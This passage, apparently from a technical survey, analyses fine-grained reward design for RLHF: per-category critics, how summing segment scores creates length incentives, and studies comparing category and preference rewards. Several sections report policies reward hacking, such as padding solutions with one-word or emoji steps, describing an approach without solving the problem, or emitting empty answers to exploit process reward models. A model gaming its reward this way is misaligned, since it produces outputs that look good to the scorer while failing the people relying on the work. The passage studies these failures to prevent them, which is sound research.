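Zhang objects to scoring unfinished texts because a reward model may not have been trained on any. This problem is probably less serious here than elsewhere, because the detector was trained on online comments, and a few complete sentences look much like a comment.

The pairwise cancellation also prevents the policy from raising its total just by writing more sentences. The scores in the question-answering experiment lack this protection. Each additional sub-sentence that passes the relevance check adds 0.3, which creates an incentive to change the length of answers.

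### One value model for all categories

Summing the rewards from several categories at each token discards information about which categories they came from. An irrelevant clause, a false name and missing information together give the final full stop of the Mont Blanc answer a reward of −1.1, but they can't be identified from that number. Wu and colleagues trained one value model on this summed reward, and PPO updates the policy using a single advantage for each token, with no category attached.

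An obvious alternative is a separate value model, or critic, for each category. In the ideal case this would leave the update unchanged. Let r_t^k be the reward that category k gives to token t before weighting, and let V_k be a critic that predicts only the future rewards of that category. Treat the KL penalty as one more category with a weight of 1. The combined reward is then

r_t = Σ_k w_k · r_t^k

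The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so if all the critics are exact, the prediction for the combined reward is

V(s_t) = Σ_k w_k · V_k(s_t)

Putting both into the definition of the revision gives

δ_t = Σ_k w_k · ( r_t^k + V_k(s_(t+1)) − V_k(s_t) ) = Σ_k w_k · δ_t^k

An advantage is a sum of revisions multiplied by powers of λ. If every category uses the same λ, the weights carry through once more:

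A_t = Σ_k w_k · A_t^k

The basic policy update multiplies each token's advantage by the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely, so the category advantages add up to the same update that a single critic would give. *ppo norm* (2023), a blog post on implementing PPO, relies on the same property and notes that the advantage is linear in the rewards and the predictions even when λ is below 1.

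In the Mont Blanc answer, three separate critics might divide the revisions as follows, with the weights already applied:

| Token | Relevance | Factual error | Completeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop after "high" | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Whymper | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Chamonix | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

The advantage of "Whymper" was −1.09. With separate critics, a developer could see that −0.60 of it came from factual error, −0.20 from completeness and −0.29 from relevance. The relevance part is entirely due to the mention of restaurants in the next clause. This breakdown would help diagnose a training run, but the policy would still be trained on the total of −1.09. Keeping the relevance penalty away from "Whymper" would require a different rule for which tokens each reward may affect.

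### Where the equivalence breaks down

Real critics make errors, and the errors of separate critics need not add up to the error of a single one. A single critic trains only on the total, so it can overestimate future relevance by 0.2, underestimate future completeness by 0.2 and appear to be exactly right. Training separate critics would correct both mistakes, which might help when the policy changes and the mistakes stop cancelling. But each critic adds errors of its own, and several full-sized critics take a lot of memory. If the critics are linear functions of the same fixed features and are fitted by least squares to the same answers, the separate fits add up exactly to the single one. Any difference in practice comes from how the critics' own networks learn.

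Critic errors can matter a lot when one objective is a strict limit. *SafeDreamer* (2023), a paper on reinforcement learning outside language models, notes that methods with a cost limit tend to perform poorly when the limit is low, and attributes this to inaccurate critics.

Normalisation can also break the equivalence. PPO implementations commonly rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. This is harmless after the categories have been added together, because their proportions stay the same. *ppo norm* shows that rescaling all the rewards together also makes no essential difference, provided that the other settings change to match. But rescaling each category separately changes the update. If factual advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5 and completeness advantages one of 0.1, dividing each by its own standard deviation makes completeness count five times as much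 as before, relative to factual error. It can also cancel the reward weights, because doubling a category's weight doubles both its advantages and their standard deviation. A developer who normalises by category therefore has to apply the weights afterwards.

The last problem is clipping, PPO's limit on how far an update may push a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 10%, a token has already become 20% more likely during the current round of updates, and two categories give it advantages of +1 and −1. If PPO adds the advantages before clipping, they cancel and the token's probability stays the same. If it clips each category separately, it blocks the upward push because the token is already past the limit, but allows the downward push because that would move the token back towards its earlier probability. The token then becomes less likely even though the two categories were evenly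 balanced. Both methods give the same result as long as no token has passed the limit, so small updates keep the difference small.

### Separate critics for helpfulness and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known language-model system with separate critics. It divides human feedback into helpfulness and harm. A reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is, with positive scores for harmful answers. Both give a single score at the end of the answer, so the system separates categories without making rewards denser. Each score has its own advantage, and therefore needs predictions from its own critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pairing a reward critic with a cost critic as the usual arrangement in reinforcement learning with safety limits.

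Training aims for the most helpful answers whose average cost stays below a limit. The two advantages enter the update in the combination

( A_reward − μ · A_cost ) / ( 1 + μ )

where μ is a multiplier that changes during training. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once the cost is below it. Dai and colleagues gave half of the KL penalty to each score. With the division by 1 + μ, this keeps the penalty equally strong whatever the multiplier is. Their equations also clip the two parts separately, so the update can differ from that of a single critic even while μ stands still.

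Having two critics is useful here because the multiplier μ changes during training. The proof that separate critics add up to a single critic assumes fixed weights. A single critic trained on reward minus μ times cost would have to relearn its predictions whenever μ changed. Separate critics avoid this because μ is not part of what either one predicts. Wu and colleagues kept their weights fixed within each run, so they had less need for separate critics.

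Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the test prompts harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. The final model was also more helpful in human comparisons, by 364 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. Much of the improvement may not be due to the critics, since every round added new human feedback and the later rounds added prompts the researchers designed to provoke harmful answers.

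In a more direct comparison, the researchers trained other models on helpfulness minus a fixed constant times cost, trying seven constants from 0.01 to 100. Very low or very high constants improved one quality at the expense of the other. Constants of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, as judge, still rated these models below the one with the moving multiplier. This is decent evidence for adjusting weights during training, but it doesn't show whether separate critics help, because the researchers never tested the moving multiplier with a single critic.

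Other researchers have extended the design without settling that point. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same two advantages to models that also process images. Constrained PPO, by Moskovitz and colleagues, allows more than two objectives. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes it as giving each reward model's value its own multiplier. Among the successors to Safe RLHF that *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists, one replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee, another constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training.

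## How adding up segment scores affects length

PPO trains the policy to raise a total reward, whether the system has one critic or several. In the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues, a longer answer has more terms in that total, so the number of sentences affects the reward even though none of the three reward models scores length.

### The value of one more sentence

Let w1 be the relevance weight and p the probability that the relevance model accepts an added sub-sentence. The sub-sentence earns +w1 with probability p and −w1 otherwise, so on average it is worth

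w1 · p − w1 · (1 − p) = w1(2p − 1)

In the same way, if w2 is the factual weight and q the probability that the factual model accepts an added sentence, the sentence is worth w2(2q − 1) for factuality. A sentence with two sub-sentences is then worth

2 · w1(2p − 1) + w2(2q − 1)

Take the standard w2 of 0.5 and a q of 0.8, close to the 82% of sentences that the factual model accepted from the trained policy. The factual part is worth 0.3, and the sentence raises the total if

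p > 0.5 − 0.075 / w1

| Relevance weight w1 | An extra sentence pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.125 |

At the standard weight of 0.3, adding a sentence that is probably true raises the total reward on average, even if the relevance model rejects almost three-quarters of such sub-sentences. Wu and colleagues did not publish this calculation, but it follows from their rewards and matches the order of the answer lengths they observed at these three weights. Copied text earns even more. If q is 0.95, the factual part adds 0.45, while two irrelevant sub-sentences subtract only 0.4 at a relevance weight of 0.2, so a completely irrelevant sentence would still earn 0.05.

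The incentive acts at the end of each sentence, when the policy either generates the end marker or begins another sentence. Suppose it stops half the time and otherwise writes one more sentence with a reward of 0.3. An accurate value model predicts 0.15 at that point. Stopping therefore has an advantage of −0.15 and continuing +0.15, so training makes the end marker less likely.

This arithmetic leaves out the KL penalty and the completeness reward. At the β of 0.3 used in this experiment, a 25-token sentence whose tokens have each become 5% more likely incurs a KL penalty of about 0.37, which is enough to cancel the gain. Copied sentences may largely avoid this penalty, because the starting policy already copied heavily. The completeness reward favours longer answers. Wu and colleagues also cut answers off at 200 tokens, which limited how much longer they could get.

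The incentive to write more or less depends on where zero lies on the scale. Adding a constant to a holistic reward has no effect because every answer gets the same extra amount, but a constant added to a segment score is counted once per segment. With scores of 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, an extra sentence could never lower the total. With scores of 0 and −1, it could never raise the relevance or factual total, and only the completeness reward would give the policy a reason to write more.

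Punctuation also affects the total score. "Balmat and Paccard climbed it first in 1786" is one sub-sentence and can score 0.3 for relevance. "Balmat and Paccard, in 1786, climbed it first" has three sub-sentences and can score 0.9. The scoring rule allows a policy to exploit this, though Wu and colleagues did not report that theirs did.

### What happens when a policy exploits the sum

The clearest example comes from mathematical reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned a reward, and a process reward model added a score between 0 and 1 for each step, so even a worthless step increased the total.

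The model learned to write many tiny steps, such as "Solve.", and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. The step scores for one solution added up to 146. On the MATH test set, accuracy was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correct answers alone. With the summed step scores added, it was 11.2% after the first pass through the training problems.

Centring the scores on zero would have made the emptiest steps lower the total, since some scored as low as 0.12. But "Solve." scored 0.93, so adding steps like it would still have raised the total. Even with a fixed penalty per step, correct solutions that Gao and colleagues padded with nonsense or repeats of an earlier step could still score higher than the originals.

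The alternatives to a sum respond differently to added text. In the Mont Blanc answer, the three sub-sentences have relevance scores of +1, +1 and −1. The table shows what happens if the policy adds three easy sub-sentences that each score +1, or a second digression that scores −1.

| | Original answer | Three easy sub-sentences added | Second digression added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 4 | 0 |
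| Mean | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Minimum | −1 | −1 | −1 |

### Averaging the scores

If the reward is the mean of the segment scores, adding a segment raises it only when that segment scores above the current average. This removes the reward for length alone, but a policy can still offset a bad segment by adding easy ones. It can also get a perfect average by writing a single safe sentence.

Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, saw the effects of dilution when they trained models on medical multiple-choice questions without the correct answers. The reward came from a model that scored each reasoning step. When they averaged the step scores, the reward rose nearly to its maximum while accuracy fell. When they used the lowest step score instead, the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four sets of questions rose from 63.5% to 74.0%.

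The same thing can happen with facts. Chen and colleagues rewarded a policy for the share of its claims that were correct, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for detail raised both the share of correct claims and the level of detail, partly because the policy added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Its win rate fell to 36.9%. When they instead combined the factual reward with one for relevance, the win rate was 54.4%, and the share of correct claims was still 23 points higher than the original model's.

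Another option is to combine the average with a measure of coverage, so that the reward favors neither padding nor extreme brevity. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes this for rubric rewards, which otherwise give a full score to an answer that meets every criterion, even if it also contains a lot of poor material. Its reward is a weighted harmonic mean of coverage and precision, where precision is the share of the answer's units that are both necessary and correct.

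Suppose an answer has eight units, four of them necessary and correct, and covers four of five required points. Its coverage is 0.8, its precision is 0.5, and their equally weighted harmonic mean is 0.62. Adding four useless units would lower the score to 0.47, while adding the missing point would raise it to 0.71. The score still depends on a judge that can tell which units are necessary, which was the main difficulty with background information in QA-Feedback.

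### Rewarding the change in score

The toxicity experiment rewarded each sentence for how much it changed the score of the text so far, so an extra sentence earns a reward only if it improves that score. The policy can still exploit flaws in the score. For example, if a polite closing sentence makes the detector rate an insulting text as less toxic, the policy earns a reward for adding one.

Gao and colleagues also used differences. They dropped the last step's process score, then rewarded each earlier step with its own score minus the next step's. Later process scores cancel out when these rewards are added up, so the total reward from any earlier step onward depends only on that step's own score and whether the final answer is correct. A policy may still favour steps that score well without being useful, but repeating them doesn't increase the total reward.

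Another method subtracts a threshold from every step score and caps the result at zero, so steps above the threshold earn nothing and steps below it get a negative score. Using both methods together gave 31.4% accuracy, compared with 30.6% for training on correct answers alone. Both methods thus prevented the collapse, but the step scores added little.

### Taking the minimum

Taking the minimum sets the reward to the worst segment's score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) developed this approach for process rewards because researchers already used the lowest step score to choose among finished solutions. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return (the total reward from that step on). Later steps get zero, since they did not cause the worst step.

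To do this with ordinary reinforcement learning code, they transform each step score r_i before adding:

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all steps, and T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. With the T of 0.1 they used, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 become about 0.001, 0.198 and 0.005. These add up to 0.204, close to the minimum score of 0.2, whereas an ordinary sum would be 1.8. The return also stays within the range of a single score however many steps there are, while the range of an ordinary sum grows with every step.

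Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both rules and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. The model's average score was 39.5 before training. With summed step rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average had fallen to about 30. The model had learned to write about its approach without solving the problem, because such steps scored highly and attempts at a solution risked a low score. With the minimum, the average reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from training on checked final answers. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised it to 53.3.

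This is strong evidence that the rule for combining scores can determine whether training works. But the figures come from the best saved version of each model, and taking the minimum score only delayed reward hacking. By training step 270, the model trained on step rewards alone was producing empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." The reward model scored each step without access to later steps, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Fan and colleagues anticipated a related problem and gave zero reward to any response without a final answer.

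The choice of baseline can also create a length incentive. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average reward at each step, solutions with more steps had more subtracted in total, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step.

Taking the minimum score suits a chain of reasoning, where one false step can ruin the conclusion, better than it suits an explanatory answer. An irrelevant remark about restaurants doesn't make a correct height for Mont Blanc wrong, and after one digression, a second wouldn't lower the score any further. The minimum also magnifies the judge's errors. If a relevance model wrongly rejected 30% of good sub-sentences, independently of one another, only about 3% of flawless ten-part answers would avoid a score of −1. Shorter answers would avoid it more often, which would encourage the policy to write less.

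### Normalising by position

A developer who sums segment scores can adjust them first. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, did this with segments of a few words. They began a new segment wherever the starting model was especially uncertain about the next token. They had no labels for individual segments, so they trained the reward model on preferences between whole answers, defining an answer's score as the average of its segment scores.

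They then used PPO to maximise the sum of the segment scores, which depends on where the scale's zero point is. Training on preferences does not fix that point, so every segment score could just as well be higher by a constant c. An answer with T segments would then gain T · c in total reward, which favours longer answers if c is positive and shorter ones if c is negative.

Subtracting the average score of all segments would correct for the constant, but it causes another problem. Answers often open with a greeting or a similar phrase that carries little information and gets a low score. Because these phrases score below the overall average, training discourages them even where they are appropriate. Yin and colleagues call the result an "impolite LM".

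To solve this, they compared each segment with others at a similar position, defined as t/T for segment t of T. They fitted the mean and standard deviation of segment scores as linear functions of the logarithm of position, using a sample of 60,000 from the preference data. During PPO, they subtracted the mean for the segment's position from its score and divided by the standard deviation. A segment of typical quality for its position then scores about zero, so adding one barely changes the total score.

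They compared this with simpler methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. The win rates below are corrected for length.

| Normalisation | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 2,446 |
| Average over all segments | 17.3% | 2,420 |
| Average over final segments | 20.3% | 2,551 |
| By position | 31.1% | 2,257 |

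Normalising by position gave the best and shortest answers, though still much longer than the original model's 1,473 characters. A single score per answer also led to long answers, averaging 2,164 characters, so summing segment scores is not the only cause of the added length.

Answer length also depended on how Yin and colleagues distributed a segment's reward. Their main method divided it equally among the segment's tokens. When they put the whole reward on one token, the average length rose to 2,666 characters, even though each segment's total was unchanged. So the value of an extra segment doesn't fully determine answer length.

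### How length links the categories

Length can create a trade-off between categories even if the model handles them completely separately. Suppose an answer has two sentences that answer the question directly and two of copied background, each with two sub-sentences. The relevance model accepts 90% of sub-sentences in the direct answers and 20% in the background. The factual model accepts 70% of the direct answers and 90% of the background. These figures are invented, but they reflect the finding that most factual errors in QA-Feedback were in direct answers.

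With a relevance weight of 0.3 and a factual weight of 0.5, each background sentence adds 0.04 to the reward. Raising the relevance weight to 0.4 makes each one worth −0.08, so dropping both background sentences increases the reward. The share of sub-sentences accepted as relevant then rises from 55% to 90%, and the share of sentences accepted as factual falls from 80% to 70%, even though the remaining sentences are unchanged. Completeness also falls if the background contained required information. A trade-off between category scores can therefore come from this arithmetic alone, without any shared representation of relevance and truth inside the model.

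## Comparison with a single preference score

A longer answer can gain in one category and lose in another, so the category scores alone don't show whether answers have improved overall. Wu and colleagues therefore compared category rewards with an ordinary preference reward on the QA-Feedback questions. Their policy was T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters.

The comparison covered four systems. The first was the starting model, trained on human answers to 1,000 questions. The second and third were copies of it trained further with PPO, one on the three category rewards and the other on a holistic reward learned from workers' preferences between whole answers. The fourth was trained only to imitate human answers to all 3,853 training questions. The scores are averages over three training runs.

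| | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Imitation of all human answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference reward | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Category rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The relevance figure is the share of sub-sentences that the relevance model accepted, and the factual figure is the share of sentences that the factual model accepted. Completeness is the average output of the completeness model. ROUGE measures how much wording an answer shares with the human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

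Category rewards did at least as well as the preference reward in every column. The preference reward achieved about four-fifths of the category rewards' gain in completeness and about half of their gain in factual accuracy. On relevance, the category rewards did not improve on the starting model, and they lead only because training on preferences made relevance worse.

### What the workers found

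Wu and colleagues also had the same group of workers mark errors in answers to 200 test questions, as they had when producing the training data. The category-trained policy made fewer relevance errors than the starting model, while the preference-trained policy made more. Both kinds of reward greatly reduced factual errors, but category rewards reduced them more.

For completeness, the workers compared answers in pairs. They also compared the overall quality of the answers from the two policies trained with PPO.

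| Category rewards compared with | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, completeness | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Imitation of all human answers, completeness | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| Preference reward, completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Preference reward, overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

A sign test, which is not in the paper, gives a rough idea of which leads could be due to chance. It ignores ties and treats every other comparison as a coin toss. On 200 questions, the completeness result against the preference reward is 39 wins to 19. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur only about 1% of the time. The overall result against the preference reward is 61 wins to 49, and the completeness result against imitation is 44 to 34. By the same test, splits at least as uneven as these would each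 occur about 30% of the time.

The gain in completeness is probably real, but the gain in overall quality could be due to chance. The comparison used too few questions to reliably detect an overall advantage of the observed size. That would take roughly 1,200 questions, more than the 948 in the whole test set.

### Several differences at once

Even where the lead is real, its cause is uncertain, because the two versions differ in at least three ways. The category version gives most of its rewards during the answer, while the preference version gives its only reward at the end. The category version also scores different kinds of error separately. Its rewards come from marked faults, while the preference reward comes from comparisons between answers.

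The kind of label may matter a great deal. The preference reward model was only slightly better than chance at predicting workers' choices, so the policy had a weak signal to learn from regardless of when the reward was given. In the category version, the researchers could also adjust the balance between relevance and completeness by setting three reward weights, but the preference version had no equivalent.

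Two further training runs would have helped to separate these causes. One could have summed the category scores and given the total at the end of the answer, keeping the categories but removing the density. The other could have divided the preference score among segments, adding density without categories.

The automatic scores are also biased towards the category version. PPO trained that version to raise the outputs of the same three reward models that later evaluated it, so part of its lead may come from exploiting those models' mistakes. Its lead on ROUGE, which neither version was trained to raise, is only 0.09 points.

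The workers' marks avoid this problem, but they follow the definitions behind the category rewards, including the narrow rule about which background counts as relevant. The comparison of overall quality depends less on those definitions. If anything, it should favour the preference version, which was trained on judgments of overall quality.

### Segment scores learned from preferences

Later research makes it possible to estimate the effect of density (how many parts of an answer get their own score) separately from the effect of dividing errors into categories. Wu and colleagues had already shown a large effect of density in their toxicity experiment, which used a single category. Other researchers have since derived scores for parts of an answer from ordinary preferences between whole answers, without error categories or marked spans.

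Yin and colleagues, for example, gave a segment reward every few words. As a control, they also averaged the same model's segment scores and gave the average once, at the end of the answer. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model trained to score | Rewards given | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 18.89% |
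| Whole answers | Once per answer | 27.05% |
| Segments | Once per answer | 27.15% |
| Segments | Once per segment | 31.05% |
| Sentences or clauses | Once per sentence or clause | 25.56% |
| Tokens | Once per token | 27.82% |
| Whole answers | Once per segment | 14.39% |

When both gave one reward per answer, the segment model was no better than the whole-answer model. It gained about four points only when it gave rewards during the answer. The control is imperfect because PPO maximised the sum of scores in one case and their average in the other. Without adjusting each score for its position, the segment model did worse than a single score.

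The result for sentences or clauses is the most relevant to the question-answering experiment. For this version, Yin and colleagues split answers at commas and semicolons as well as full stops, so its units are similar to the sub-sentences of the relevance reward. It had a higher raw win rate than the whole-answer version, 32.92% against 29.07%, but its answers were also longer. After correction for length it had a lower win rate, so more frequent rewards don't guarantee better answers.

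The advantage of short segments also held for other starting models. With segment rewards instead of a whole-answer reward, the length-corrected win rate rose from 19.39% to 26.19% for a version of Phi3.1-mini and from 21.20% to 25.11% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

### Sentence scores as changes in a running score

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores each sentence by how much it changes the score of the text so far, as in the toxicity experiment. Adding up these changes would give back a whole-answer score, so the reward model also learns a weight for each sentence and scores an answer by the weighted sum of the changes. It learns both the sentence scores and the weights from preferences between whole answers.

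Suppose the running score of the Mont Blanc answer starts at 0, rises to 0.6 after the sentence about its height and falls to 0.4 after the sentence about Whymper. The changes are +0.6 and −0.2. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the sentence rewards are +0.18 and −0.14, and the answer's score is 0.04. The policy trains without a value model, so each token's advantage is the sum of the sentence rewards still to come, minus a KL penalty.

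The sentence-level reward model chose the better answer in 80.72% of pairs on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 78.00% for a whole-answer model trained on the same data. Most of the gain came from reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 81.83% to 88.89%. Accuracy rose by less than one point on the benchmark's harder chat questions.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-3B with each reward model and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the answers. The policy trained on sentence rewards beat the one trained on whole-answer rewards 58.5% of the time, but only 51.4% after correction for answer length. With 805 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so the corrected result is indistinguishable from a tie.

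Qiu and colleagues also tested a version that gave the sum of the sentence rewards at the end. The policy with separate sentence rewards won 55.8% of comparisons against this version, or 53.4% after correction. This is a cleaner test of reward density than the one by Yin and colleagues, because both versions use the same reward model and give the same total reward. The result suggests a small benefit that might be due to chance.

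### Dividing one score among sentences and tokens

Another approach keeps an ordinary whole-answer reward model and divides its score afterwards. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each sentence matters by deleting a word from it and measuring the change in score. It does this up to three times per sentence. It then sets each sentence's share using a rule modelled on Nash bargaining, a game-theory method for sharing a joint gain. The rule favours divisions that give every sentence more than a negligible share. A small network then divides each share among the sentence's tokens.

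In practice, PPO computes one advantage A for the whole answer and adjusts it for each token:

A_t = A · [ (1 − m) + m · clip(w_t / w̄) ]

Here w_t is the token's share, w̄ is the average share, m sets the strength of the adjustment, and the clip function limits extreme values. The shares are never negative, so every token's advantage has the same sign as A. If the Mont Blanc answer did better than expected, this method would still raise the probability of the name Whymper, though perhaps by less than it raises the probability of the correct height. A separate factual reward could lower the probability of the name while raising that of the height.

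The researchers trained Gemma-2-9B on prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared the full method with ordinary RLHF using the same reward model, and with a version that divided the score only among sentences.

| Full method compared with | Judge | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | GPT-4o-mini | 53.0% | 10.5% | 36.5% |
| Ordinary RLHF | Larger reward model | 51.1% | 9.4% | 39.5% |
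| Sentences only | GPT-4o-mini | 54.5% | 10.1% | 35.4% |
| Sentences only | Larger reward model | 49.5% | 5.9% | 44.6% |

The full method scored higher than ordinary RLHF with both judges, but their results differ on how much the sentence step contributes. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the full method's margin over the sentence-only version was slightly larger than its margin over ordinary RLHF, which suggests that dividing the score among sentences did little by itself. With the larger reward model, the sentence step accounts for more than half of the gain. The sentence step improved training stability more consistently than it improved the judges' scores. At high learning rates, adjusting only the tokens tended to destabilise early training, while dividing the score among sentences did not.

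### Where the credit goes

A recent GRPO method shows that the placement of rewards matters more than their number. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient of a whole-answer reward model to estimate whether changing each token's probability would raise the score. The method gives more of the answer's advantage to tokens where the planned update should help most. The average weight stays at 1, so the average advantage is the same as in ordinary GRPO.

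On AlpacaEval, this raised the raw win rate of the Qwen3-14B base model from 37.4% to 49.6%. When the researchers randomly shuffled the same weights among the tokens of each answer, the rate fell to 32.6%, below that of ordinary GRPO. The version of the model that already followed instructions well gained much less, rising from 72.8% to 73.7%, which is within the variation between training runs. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate by about three points for the base model and five for the instruction-tuned version.

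Researchers have also tried deriving rewards for parts of an answer from the scores that a whole-answer reward model gives to unfinished text. This worked badly in all three studies that tested it. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, it left the policy worse than before training. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the resulting policy lost 76.5% of comparisons with the one trained on proper sentence rewards, or 59.5% after correction for length. Hu and colleagues tested a method of this type called RED, which had a win rate of 13.2%, compared with 37.4% for ordinary GRPO. These results support Zhang's warning about scoring half-finished answers. They also mean that some of the benefit of dense rewards depends on training a reward model specifically to score parts of an answer.

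### How much density explains

Excluding ties, workers preferred the category-trained policy to the preference-trained one in 55% of comparisons of overall quality. In the later studies, denser rewards alone produced similar leads. Qiu and colleagues' sentence rewards won 53% to 56% of comparisons against the same total reward given at the end. The full method in *S2T-RLHF* won 56% to 59% of comparisons against ordinary RLHF, excluding ties. The tasks, models and judges differ too much to subtract one figure from another, but denser rewards could plausibly account for the category-trained policy's entire lead in overall quality.

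The timing of the reward is a less convincing explanation for the difference in relevance. Giving the same total reward earlier helps the policy find answers with a high total, but it doesn't change which answers have one. If the preference reward gave high scores to complete answers even when they contained irrelevant background, dividing it more finely would not correct that. A separate relevance reward penalises the background directly. The fall in relevance under preference training is therefore probably due more to which answers the preference reward scored highly, or to errors in that reward, than to its timing. If so, the categories helped mainly by controlling the balance between kinds of error.

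Testing this would require a reward that scores error types separately but is given only once per answer. The closest example is the factuality reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which combines several terms into one score per answer. The relevance term raised the policy's win rate, so the choice of terms matters even when the reward is given only once. But for that term, a language model judges whether the answer is better than one from the original model, so it is closer to an overall preference than to a judgment of relevance alone.

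### Evidence from newer models

The question-answering results are now mainly of historical interest. Much of the experiment concerned how to restrain or use T5-large's tendency to copy from the passages. When Wu and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same task with one example in 2023, its answers were already mostly concise and factual, but they lacked background needed to clarify ambiguous questions. A policy that starts out producing such answers has less irrelevant text to remove and more missing information to add, so the three rewards might affect it quite differently.

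Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between the three category rewards and a preference reward on a current model. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reuses the task and all three reward models, but it uses them to test a method for controlling several objectives by merging models and guiding their output. It does not test whether the category rewards are better than a preference score.

There is reason for caution, because Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of any of five other methods for making models more factual. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, almost none of the differences from the original model were significant improvements.

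One of the five, FactAlign, adds sentence-level factual labels to labels for whole answers. Its released model scored 2.68 points higher than its starting point on a measure combining precision and the number of supported claims. But when Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the general-purpose part of the training data, the score fell by 2.64 points, compared with a published gain of 24.8 points. The FactAlign paper also reported no gain without that data, so the sentence labels alone don't explain the published improvement.

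## Steering by changing weights or leaving out a reward

If separate categories help mainly by controlling the balance between kinds of error, a developer should be able to change that balance on purpose. Wu and colleagues tested this by training their question-answering policy with three different weights on the relevance reward, and by leaving out each of the three rewards in turn. Each setting needed its own training run, unlike with methods that alter a model after training.

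A useful standard for such tests is selective control, which means changing one category while the others stay about the same. Some tolerance is needed because even two runs with identical settings differ a little. The standard also depends on what the scores measure. The relevance and factual scores are shares of an answer's segments, so a policy can raise them by removing bad segments or adding good ones. A reader may care more about the number of false statements in an answer than about their share.

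### Three relevance weights

Wu and colleagues kept the factual weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3, and set the relevance weight to 0.4, 0.3 or 0.2. These are the results on the test questions:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 | 99 |
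| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 | 110 |

A higher relevance weight made the answers shorter and more relevant, but less factual and less complete. The researchers read 30 randomly chosen examples and found this pattern in 24 of them. Judging by the scores, changing the relevance weight reliably steers the policy but affects more than relevance. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 increased relevance by 0.21 but lowered factual accuracy by 0.10 and completeness by 0.47.

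One of the paper's examples suggests that the weight changed how much the policy copied from a passage before it stopped. The question was when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side. With a weight of 0.4, the policy copied three sentences, covering secret French supplies in 1775, the Treaty of Alliance in 1778, and later Spanish and Dutch help. With 0.3, it copied the same three sentences and added one about Britain's declaration of war on France. With 0.2, it wrote the same four sentences but included a phrase, missing from the 0.3 version, that named the treaties.

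A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a similar result for the whole test set. It multiplies each share by the average length to estimate how many tokens of an answer the reward models accepted or rejected. This assumes that accepted and rejected segments are about equally long.

| Relevance weight | Accepted as relevant | Rejected as irrelevant | Accepted as factual | Rejected as not factual |
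|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 48 | 27 | 57 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 51 | 48 | 81 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 47 | 63 | 94 | 15 |

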